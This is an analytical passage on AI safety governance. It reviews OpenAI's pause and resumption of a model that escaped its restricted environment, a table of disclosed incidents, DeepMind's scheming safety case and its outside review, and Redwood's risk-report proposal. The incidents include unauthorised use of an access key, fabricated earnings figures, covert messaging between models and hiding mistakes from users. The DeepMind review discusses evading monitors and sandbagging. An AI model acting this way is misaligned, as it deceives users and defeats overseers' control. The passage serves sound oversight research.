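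OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller case for resuming. The post, dated 20 July, concerns a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model repeatedly got round restrictions. In one test, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it.

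OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. On this basis, it restored limited internal access.

This is a justification, and readers can examine its assumptions. It depends on past failures being a good guide to future ones. A replay can show that a monitor recognises known kinds of misbehaviour, but a persistent model may invent new kinds. OpenAI warns that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect.

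The size of the set matters too, and OpenAI does not give it. Suppose that it contained 20 serious failures and the monitor caught all of them. By the method used for the invented network test in the first section, the monitor could still be missing up to about 14% of such failures:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If OpenAI chose the failures because they were memorable, the true miss rate could be higher.

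The argument also depends on OpenAI's severity ratings. Its examples of low-severity misses include a model that explored other machines without a good reason and tried, but failed, to enter some belonging to other employees. In another case, the model tried to stop every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The damage would probably have been limited even if the command had worked. But rating misses by what happened makes them look less severe than rating them by what the model attempted, and OpenAI does not say which it did.

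Finally, OpenAI has to assume that the benefits of restoring access are worth the remaining risk. This is easier to defend for limited internal access than for a public release, but OpenAI does not weigh the benefits against the risk in its post.

OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably the company detects circumvention. On the day it published the post, it found the first evidence that its agents might have been involved in the Hugging Face breach, which had ended a week earlier. The post does not mention Hugging Face, and the new monitor may well have been better than the systems that missed the breach. But the missed breach is a reason to ask for the monitor's detection rate before treating the lack of detected circumvention as reassuring.

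Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objects to the remedy. He argues that a model that looks for ways round its restrictions has a basic fault, and that catching individual attempts will fail as models get better at them. This is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI also retrained the model. But he does identify a limit of the replay, which tested whether OpenAI's safeguards could catch the misbehaviour, so a good result would not show that the model had become less inclined to misbehave.

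### Publishing before the explanation is ready

In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a policy for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other incidents.

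Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the company's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, including those that may require OpenAI to notify another organisation, have no fixed timetable.

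OpenAI will publish a report even if it has not finished fixing the problem. According to Financial Express, each report will describe the incident, any harm, how OpenAI discovered it and how far the investigation went. It will also give OpenAI's view of the implications, open questions, and measures OpenAI has taken or plans to take. The list does not include a reason for continuing to use the model while the problem remains unfixed.

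Financial Express also lists the six incidents with the dates on which OpenAI discovered them:

| Discovered in 2026 | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Agents working together shared files through public websites, although the task called for local files only |
| 25 May | A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones |
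| 25 May | A model put a file on the internet, without telling the user, so that it could cite the file as a source |
| 25 May | Models exchanged messages across separate training tasks through an internal software repository |
| 9 July | During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from users |
| 9 August | An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its own summaries |

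According to Asianet Newsable, the instructions in the August case included directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

OpenAI published the most recent of the six incidents after 38 days and the oldest after five months. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" because it often collected several cases for one report or held them for a new model's system card.

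Faster publication might have helped in the message-board case, which appears to be an early stage of the same behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. Under its new twelve-day limit, counted from 25 May, OpenAI would have had to publish by about 10 June, a month before the attack. It did not yet have a full explanation, but it knew enough to warn other developers, who could have checked their own agents for the same behaviour. The warning might also have reached the leaders at OpenAI who failed to recognise the message board's importance in July. This assumes that somebody would have flagged the case and that OpenAI would not have sent it for a larger investigation.

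Reporting quickly is risky when the report includes a cause. In July the press understood from OpenAI that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions, and METR and Redwood did not dispute this until five weeks later. Their own view also changed as they worked. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen to cover agents that had used the message board, and they revised and expanded their report substantially. A report written after the first visit would have relied on a sample that over-represented agents involved in the attack.

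Developers can reduce this drawback by publishing what they know and marking the cause as provisional. OpenAI (2026) did something similar when it issued its first notice about Hugging Face on 21 July and later added dated updates. But early readers may never see the updates. A quick report also gives them little help in deciding whether the developer should have stopped using the model, because the investigation needed to answer this has hardly begun.

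### The Medicare portal

A June 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and a web portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, illustrates the purpose of a reporting deadline. OpenAI knew about the incident in August but did not report it to the government until 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it and more than ten weeks after it happened.

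An organisation in the government's position can act as soon as it has a date and a description of what the model did. It can search its own records, look for damage and close any security gap without knowing what the model was trying to achieve or how its training went wrong. A deadline for disclosing these facts means a developer can't use its uncertainty about the explanation as a reason for silence, which would harm the people affected.

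OpenAI's new process would not necessarily have prevented the delay. Its deadlines concern publication, and OpenAI may put a case that affects another organisation on the track that has no timetable. The incidents that matter most to outsiders could therefore take longest to be published. Delaying publication in such cases is reasonable, since publishing might alert attackers to a weakness before the victim has repaired it. This does not justify a delay in telling the victim, because a developer could notify the affected organisation within days and publish later. The European Union's code of practice makes a similar distinction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Under the code, developers report serious incidents to the authorities by fixed deadlines, and not to the public.

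OpenAI decides for itself whether to disclose an incident and which track it belongs on. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until then, when an incident goes undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI missed it, is still investigating it or decided not to publish it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered the incidents known by early September. He wants legislators to expand those laws so that disclosure no longer depends on the company involved.

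## A safety case under outside review: Google DeepMind on scheming

In a safety case, a developer argues in advance that a certain kind of failure will not happen, or is unlikely enough to accept. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims of its own. Outside reviewers published a detailed criticism of it in April 2026.

### How a safety case works

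A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help". The author divides it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing those until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. In the invented network test from the first section, the 100 failed runs support only one sub-claim, that the model fails on the practice network. The author needs other evidence for the other sub-claims, and must explain why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim.

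The author states the assumptions and the setting in which the case holds, such as who can use the model and with which tools. If the developer later adds a tool, the argument may no longer apply. Buhl and colleagues stress that the top claim must be about outcomes. A developer that followed every recommended practice still has to show that the resulting system is safe enough. Until it does, readers should assume that the system is unsafe.

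A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim (for example, a report that the model had broken into a similar network). Others undermine the evidence (for example, signs that the model had recognised the test and held back). The author has to answer each defeater, or concede it and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively, and safety cases spread as an alternative. A 2007 standard from the UK Ministry of Defence describes a "compelling,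 comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Buhl and colleagues expect AI developers to argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe (known as an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would not use its abilities for harm. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, is the other main starting point for this work. It concentrates on decisions to deploy a system and on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since built on the Clymer framework with a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of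 a control argument, which relies on restrictions and monitoring to contain a model that might be hostile.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, for use inside the company. It tried to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned (had aims its developer did not intend). DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder. It considered three ways a scheming model might do harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people into bad decisions.

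Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the reasoning claim by claim. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. **Assumption.** DeepMind labels the support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short appeal to past experience.
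2. DeepMind will oversee the model at least as well as it oversees employees. **Assumption**, which DeepMind concedes may fail.
3. A misaligned model would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans. **Inference** from steps 1 and 2.
4. It would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. **Assumption**, with citations to experts.
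5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on tests of stealth. **Test result**, but a mixed one, since two of the five tests pointed the other way.
6. The tests measure the stealth that real scheming would require. **Assumption**, with some support from the design of the tests.
7. Gemini 2.5 Pro largely failed eleven tests of situational awareness. **Test result.**
8. A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness. **Assumption.**
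9. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore lacks at least one ability that it would need, and cannot cause severe harm by scheming. **Conclusion.**

The tests record what the model did, but DeepMind relies entirely on assumptions about people, oversight and awareness to judge how much stealth or awareness a schemer would need.

The last step has a logical advantage. If a schemer needs both abilities, DeepMind only has to be right that the model lacks one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that DeepMind is wrong about stealth and a 10% chance that it is wrong about situational awareness. If these errors were independent, the chance of making both would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But both conclusions rely on the same kind of test, so a single fault could produce both errors. If half of each 10% came from one shared cause, such as the model holding back in every test, the chance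 of a double error would be

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

or about 5%. The second ability would then provide much less extra protection than it seems to.

### Who reviewed it, and how

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Their experience covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had not worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they began, and it could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents.

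The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the bias that authors can develop towards their own conclusions (an objection to safety cases discussed in the next section). They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. It sets a demanding standard, requiring that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion.

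The reviewers also judged the argument as though DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, though they could not establish whether it had. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the argument, but DeepMind later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. If DeepMind meant the paper only as research, some of the criticism is too harsh, because few research papers include a hazard log or a plan for verifying safety requirements. DeepMind could have avoided the problem by stating which decision, if any, the argument supported.

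### The gaps

#### The claim and the system

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper. Elsewhere it had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also found that the top claim was broader than the argument for it, because the claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model while the text is about harm through scheming.

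DeepMind also did not specify the system in which the model would run. A model inside a company usually has tools, stored memory, access rights and programs that monitor it. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work. DeepMind tested only the language model, but the other components can supply some of the abilities it lacks. For example, a prompt might include information about the model's surroundings, and software that links many small actions might produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious.

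The setting was also unclear, because "internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A mistake in an Android update would have very different consequences from one in a research team's code.

#### Oversight

The assumption about employees is the weakest part of the argument. The reviewers challenge it with two disasters, neither of which required any special skill at hiding. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that affected 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

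These cases refute the assumption as DeepMind worded it, but they weaken the argument about scheming less. Both were accidents, so they do not show that someone who intended harm could have escaped detection. They do show that severe harm can happen before anyone reacts, in which case a schemer would have little need to hide. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. A trader who deliberately deceives his own bank would be a closer parallel. The reviewers mention one such case, at Société Générale, but only in passing.

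DeepMind had itself noted reasons why a model might be harder to oversee than a person, but it did not resolve these defeaters. A model can act faster, has more opportunities to do harm, and may write more code than people can check. A developer may also supervise it less closely to save money.

#### Whether the tests measure the right thing

The reviewers consider two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks after doing something subversive. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program would not detect it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, and a very stealthy model should have done better. A long test of strategic rule-breaking was less informative, because a model could fail it through bad planning. In another test, models steered people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, but this may reflect persuasiveness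 more than stealth.

The eleven tests of situational awareness were less varied than their number suggests. In nine, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model could understand its situation and still fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that a model builds over many conversations.

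To weigh the results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each one would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, and that a model with it would still fail 60% of the time, because the tests miss many forms of awareness. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. Someone who started out undecided, at 50%, should then be only about 61% confident that a model that failed lacks awareness. These figures are invented. The reviewers published no numbers, because they thought that any they chose would be too subjective, and gave verbal ratings instead:

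| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model did worse than humans on these tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the best humans | Weak |
| The model failed the situational-awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

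The ratings fall as the claims move from the tests to real use. Even the test results get only a moderate rating, partly because DeepMind compared the model with very few people. DeepMind acknowledged this and advised readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, could affect both sets of results. The reviewers say DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but took no specific measures against it. This makes the argument about situational awareness partly circular, because a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and hold back. The models most able to mislead the testers are therefore the ones the tests are supposed to identify.

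The reviewers go further and argue that behavioural tests can never be enough when the potential harm is severe. Engineers of safety-critical systems often aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the method used for the invented network test, a developer would need about three billion clean runs to support such a figure, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the test. This is a good objection to relying on tests alone. However, the reviewers list as a gap the lack of "a proof" that the model did not sandbag, and it is not clear that anyone could supply one for a current model. More practically, they suggest looking for evidence inside the model and using methods that draw out hidden abilities.

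#### The remaining risk and the expiry date

The reviewers list about twenty defeaters, roughly half of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risk that the defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The argument therefore does not justify a decision, even if every step in it is sound.

DeepMind limited the argument to the immediate successors of the models it had tested, within four months, so it does not cover the company's current models. The reviewers wanted a limit tied to measurable changes as well as a date, because the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are trying to improve. For example, being able to plan and understand its surroundings makes a model more useful as an assistant, but would also make it more capable of scheming.

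### What the reviewers ask for

For a review of this kind, developers should supply:

- the decision that the case is meant to support
- the exact version of the model, its tools, memory and monitors, and the people who will use it
- the full design of each test, including prompts, pass marks, human comparisons and any measures against sandbagging
- a list of hazards, a numerical limit on the risk from each, and an estimate of what remains after safeguards
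- the weakest parts of the argument, and the evidence that would overturn it
- the changes to the model or its use that would make the case invalid.

Ideally, trusted reviewers could also run the tests themselves, read records of the model's actions and watch the monitors at work. If a developer can't allow this, the reviewers want at least sample records, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the safeguards were in place. A developer that withholds evidence for security or commercial reasons should acknowledge that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

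Much of what the reviewers asked for was factual. Although the justification was unusually explicit, they still needed descriptions of the system, its users and its oversight to judge it. A disclosure requirement could also have produced those descriptions. Going beyond disclosure, the reviewers also asked why the tests should predict behaviour in real use, why a pass mark is where it is, and why the remaining risk is tolerable.

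### What the argument adds to the scores

DeepMind's test scores show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at covering its tracks and rarely noticed that it could change its own settings. Readers could not have learned from the scores alone that DeepMind's conclusion depends on how well it supervises its staff, which none of the tests covers, or that DeepMind was prepared to accept a model with considerable stealth, as long as it stayed below the level of the best humans.

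Because DeepMind stated these premises, outsiders could challenge them. The CrowdStrike example required no access to the model, only a clear statement of DeepMind's assumptions. The reviewers could also compare the citations with the claims they were meant to support. DeepMind cited two papers to show that situational awareness is necessary, but one of them also describes alignment failures that do not require it.

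Outsiders cannot check other parts of the argument because they do not know who approves the model's work, how quickly someone can stop it, or what it can reach on the company's network. DeepMind released its tests, so researchers can run them on other models. But repeating a test in isolation will not show what Gemini could do with the company's tools and data, or whether it deliberately underperformed when DeepMind tested it.

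The safety case's dependence on oversight affects DeepMind's customers. In a follow-up study, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) imagined a robotics company that wanted Gemini 2.5 to write code for machines that work alongside people. They tried to reuse DeepMind's case for this company and found that they could not rely on it, because a customer gets the model without the oversight that DeepMind assumed. They concluded that DeepMind had really written a control argument, since its claim that the model could not do harm depended on people watching the model.

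The imaginary company therefore had to devise its own controls, such as checks on the code and ways to shut down affected robots. The study's new case set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for its top claim but did not explain where the number came from, which shows that experienced critics of DeepMind's acceptability standard had trouble justifying one of their own. Most of the 18 defeaters the case lists also remain unresolved. The company decided only to continue investing in the safety case and the controls, and not yet to deploy the model. The result still counts partly in favor of safety cases, because the exercise stopped the company from borrowing a conclusion that did not apply to it.

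Barrett and colleagues doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. The breach isn't direct evidence about Gemini, but a developer that now wants to argue that a comparable model is too weak to scheme will have to explain why its tests should count for more than what those agents did. If it can't, it will have to rely on safeguards or on the model's aims, both of which are harder for outsiders to verify than a model's failure on a test.

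### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. In AI safety cases, by contrast, researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have not revealed a problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

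They add that this weakens the usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI, which is their record in other industries. That record comes from using the whole practice, so AI developers who keep only the final argument can't assume that it will work as well.

Some of the departures are technical. Feakins and colleagues found that a template for cyber inability arguments attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to connect them, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case found the same fault in it. Feakins and colleagues also object to a recommendation by Clymer and colleagues that regulators should read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them, and their inventors had intended them to replace safety cases. This history does not settle whether risk cases would help in AI. The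 reviewers of DeepMind's case found a milder method useful for exposing new doubts. They wrote three counter-arguments to show that DeepMind had not yet justified its conclusion, without trying to show that the model would cause severe harm.

The misunderstanding may also have affected the debate over disclosure. Bowen and colleagues, arguing for fuller test results, objected that a developer with one compelling safety case could stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of British defence practice, in which safety work continues as long as a system is in use. If they are right, the objection applies to the short version of the safety case that AI researchers have tended to propose, and much less to the original.

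Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) share the general concern. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they find that new safety practices in AI often conflict with established risk management and may even undermine it. But they distinguish these conflicts from problems without scientific consensus, which seem harder to solve through better engineering practice alone.

One could reply that Feakins and colleagues exaggerate the difference. Buhl and colleagues mention that a developer can start a safety case before building a system and update it throughout the system's life, and they use deployment mainly as their leading example. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it too brief. OpenAI has since started writing safety cases before training runs, a practice that a later section examines.

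A better reply is that a safety case for an AI model will have to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an aircraft would. Engineers can usually explain which part of an aircraft's design prevents a failure. Developers do not design a language model's capacity for scheming in this way, and they cannot yet inspect a model to determine what it can do. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that formal mathematical methods could work on such complex systems.

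The history of a model's development still matters. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI traced part of the agents' behaviour to training that had sometimes rewarded them for using forbidden methods. A safety case that covered only the agents' final test scores would have omitted this, although it was among the best available reasons to expect trouble. DeepMind leaves a similar gap in its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it takes almost all of its evidence from behavioural tests and does not describe what it did during training to make scheming less likely.

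## Redwood Research's argument for risk reports instead of safety cases

Redwood Research expects that if the public asks AI developers for safety cases, it will mostly get bad ones. Redwood set out this view in a blog post that Feakins and colleagues attribute to a researcher named Greenblatt. It wants developers to publish a report on the evidence for and against catastrophic risk instead, with a safety case as at most one part of the report.

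### The argument

Redwood does not expect companies to write serious safety cases that hold up for the risks it worries about most. In its view, readers will therefore have to judge a model's danger from the underlying evidence, so developers might as well focus on publishing that evidence. DeepMind's safety case fits this prediction fairly well. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. But even this weak safety case was informative, because it exposed DeepMind's assumption about employees to criticism.

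Redwood also thinks that writing a safety case impairs researchers' judgement, because their task is to argue that a model is safe. The worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. Redwood concedes that people writing a risk report could also come under strong pressure to play down concerns, but thinks that explicitly asking them to find the best arguments on both sides would still help. It cites no study showing that the assigned task affects researchers' judgement, but other industries have relevant experience.

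Redwood thinks the bias would be worse because a company that could not make a good safety case would very likely go ahead anyway. The authors could then affect how the company looks but not what it does. One reader replied online that the situation would be quite different if somebody evaluated the cases and could block research that looked unsafe. That is true, but while a veto would give the authors more reason to find problems early, it would also give them more reason to hide any they could not fix.

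Experts disagree considerably about the risks from powerful AI, so Redwood argues that evidence is more useful than a verdict. Someone who suspects that models hold back during tests can discount a test that found no problems and look at records of real use, if the developer publishes both. However, Redwood accepts that whoever writes a risk report must decide which evidence is important. People who disagree about the risk will often disagree about that too, and a biased selection of evidence may be harder to spot than a bad argument.

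Finally, Redwood argues that current safety policies are "extremely weak and vague", so readers learn little about the danger from a finding that a company complied with its policy. For example, outsiders cannot tell which areas of expertise would count towards Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons. This is a good objection to reports about compliance, but not to safety cases, which have to show more than compliance.

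### The proposed report

The report would cover the current and near-future risk at one company. Redwood would include:

- whether the company followed its safety commitments, and how effectively
- incidents, including misaligned behaviour, security failures and mistakes that could increase the risk later
- interviews with relevant employees about the risks and about future capabilities
- risks that the company does not have enough evidence to rule out
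- the biggest problems with the company's processes and policies.

A risk report should give readers all the significant non-public information that would help them estimate the risk. Under this standard, OpenAI's first report after May 2026 would have had to mention the message board that its staff had seen agents using. A report would not have to include a stated level of risk.

The company would publish a redaction policy that let it remove key intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and possibly very dangerous information. If a redaction hid something important, the company would have to flag it. Publicly named reviewers without conflicts of interest would check whether the redactions followed the policy and say whether they removed key evidence. The reviewers could also request more information and give the public their own judgement of the level of risk. The company could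 respond before publication.

Ideally, Redwood would have outsiders write the report as well. They would work inside the company with the same access as employees, but outside its management structure. Redwood is not sure they would do better than employees at a company with a strong safety team. It prefers outsiders partly for tactical reasons, because it is easier to criticise a company for refusing a particular reviewer than for how it staffs an internal team. It also worries that employees might share less with one another if an outsider could report what they said.

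In one version of the proposal, Redwood suggests reviewers might sign a contract not to accept compensation from any AI company for the next five years. Somebody would have to decide whether free access to models, such as METR used when investigating the Hugging Face breach, counts as compensation.

Redwood admits that its proposal would be fairly expensive. It is open to delaying the full version until AI can substantially speed up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. It is also open to starting the full version once a company cannot confidently rule out a catastrophe, which Redwood thinks is already true of every leading developer. In either case, it wants trials to begin immediately.

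### The burden of proof

Redwood itself raises the main objection to its proposal, which is that a developer should have to show that it is safe to proceed, and should stop if it can't. A risk report would let the developer publish its evidence and carry on without making any claim about safety. The evidence is likely to be sparse, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. When evidence is this limited, it matters politically whether the public hears that a company cannot argue for safety or that there is no compelling evidence of risk.

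An invented example shows what the difference could mean in practice. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Company A tests its model thoroughly and would find evidence of danger 80% of the time if the model were dangerous. Company B does little testing and would find it 10% of the time. Neither ever gets a false alarm, and neither finds anything. The reader's estimates should now be:

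Company A: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.048

Company B: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.184

Both companies can truthfully report that they found no evidence of danger, although the risk is about 5% for A's model and 18% for B's. If only evidence of danger can stop a project, both continue, and B has saved money by not looking for it. If a developer must show that the risk is below 10%, A can continue but B must do more testing.

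The risk report Redwood proposes would show some of this difference, because B would have to list the dangers it could not rule out. But B could still release the model the day after publishing the list.

In its reply, Redwood agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, and that people should object when a developer of highly capable models cannot meet it. But Redwood doubts that this would work, because it thinks developers would write poor safety cases and does not expect complaints about their quality to be compelling enough to trigger strong action. It also expects that employees focused on safety cases would be less likely to look for evidence of risk.

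Redwood adds that outsiders do not know what secret models a company has. They also know too little about how it trains its models to be confident that the models are not holding back in tests. It is therefore unclear whether any company could currently demonstrate safety to outsiders without giving them much more access. If every company always fails a test, the results do not show which company is more dangerous. Redwood suggests that campaigners may do better to save their loudest protests for when the risk is high or there is compelling evidence that it is substantial.

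This is a good argument against relying on safety cases to stop a dangerous project. Barrett and colleagues published their criticism of DeepMind's case almost a year after the case appeared, when DeepMind's time limit on the argument had already passed. However, Redwood does not explain why evidence without a conclusion would be more likely to make a company stop. Waiting for compelling evidence could also be dangerous, because the first such evidence might be an accident.

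Redwood also concedes that developers should announce when they can no longer argue compellingly for a high degree of safety, and that they should "plausibly" try to write a safety case, which reviewers could criticise in the risk report. A developer that wrote both a risk report and a safety case would disclose the evidence and justify its decision. The remaining disagreement is over whether the justification should be compulsory. If it is optional, the weak arguments that most need scrutiny can be left out by the developers who hold them.

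### Whether the name matters

Another commenter on the post doubted that calling the document a risk report would change what researchers wrote, because those reluctant to discuss an extreme danger in a safety case would have little more incentive to do so in a risk report.

Besides changing the document's name, Redwood would require its authors to report incidents and gaps in the evidence, and would let outsiders check what they left out. These requirements would probably affect what the authors wrote. Without them, the proposal would be only a change of name, and this objection would be hard to answer. But a law could attach the same requirements to a safety case, so they are not a reason to give up safety cases.

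Feakins and colleagues reply that people who write a proper safety case already collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism is fair to much recent work on AI, and that it repeats an old concern in safety engineering about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what an organisation already believes. The best-known example is the loss of a British military aircraft.

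### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had just refuelled in the air, and fuel had probably overflowed into a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The bay had no system for putting out a fire.

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a ministry project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

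Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech eight years later, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said that the safety case had produced a large amount of paperwork stating that the aircraft was safe "when manifestly it was not". Its writers had considered the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Army Technology reports that the head of the project team said they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He thought a higher grade was warranted and would have led to further action.

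The executive summary of the review, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a series of failures:

- BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard was in both groups. BAE deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left in this state.
- The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable".
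- QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the reports.
- In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that this assumption fatally undermined the process. He found a similar problem in military safety cases generally. The people writing them argued that equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe, and the results were often "self-fulfilling prophesies".

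This supports Redwood's concern about bias, but does not show that the safety case format caused the bias. The assumption came from the aircraft's record, so the same people might have written an equally complacent risk report. Some of the other failures had little to do with confirmation bias. BAE withheld information from its customer, and QinetiQ approved reports it had not read.

Better disclosure would have shown the ministry that the work was unfinished. In a report of the kind Redwood proposes, BAE would have had to state plainly how many hazards were still open. But someone would still have had to decide whether the Nimrod could fly with an unresolved fire hazard. The project team made that decision when it called the hazard tolerable. Its reasoning was poor, and the adviser that should have challenged it did not.

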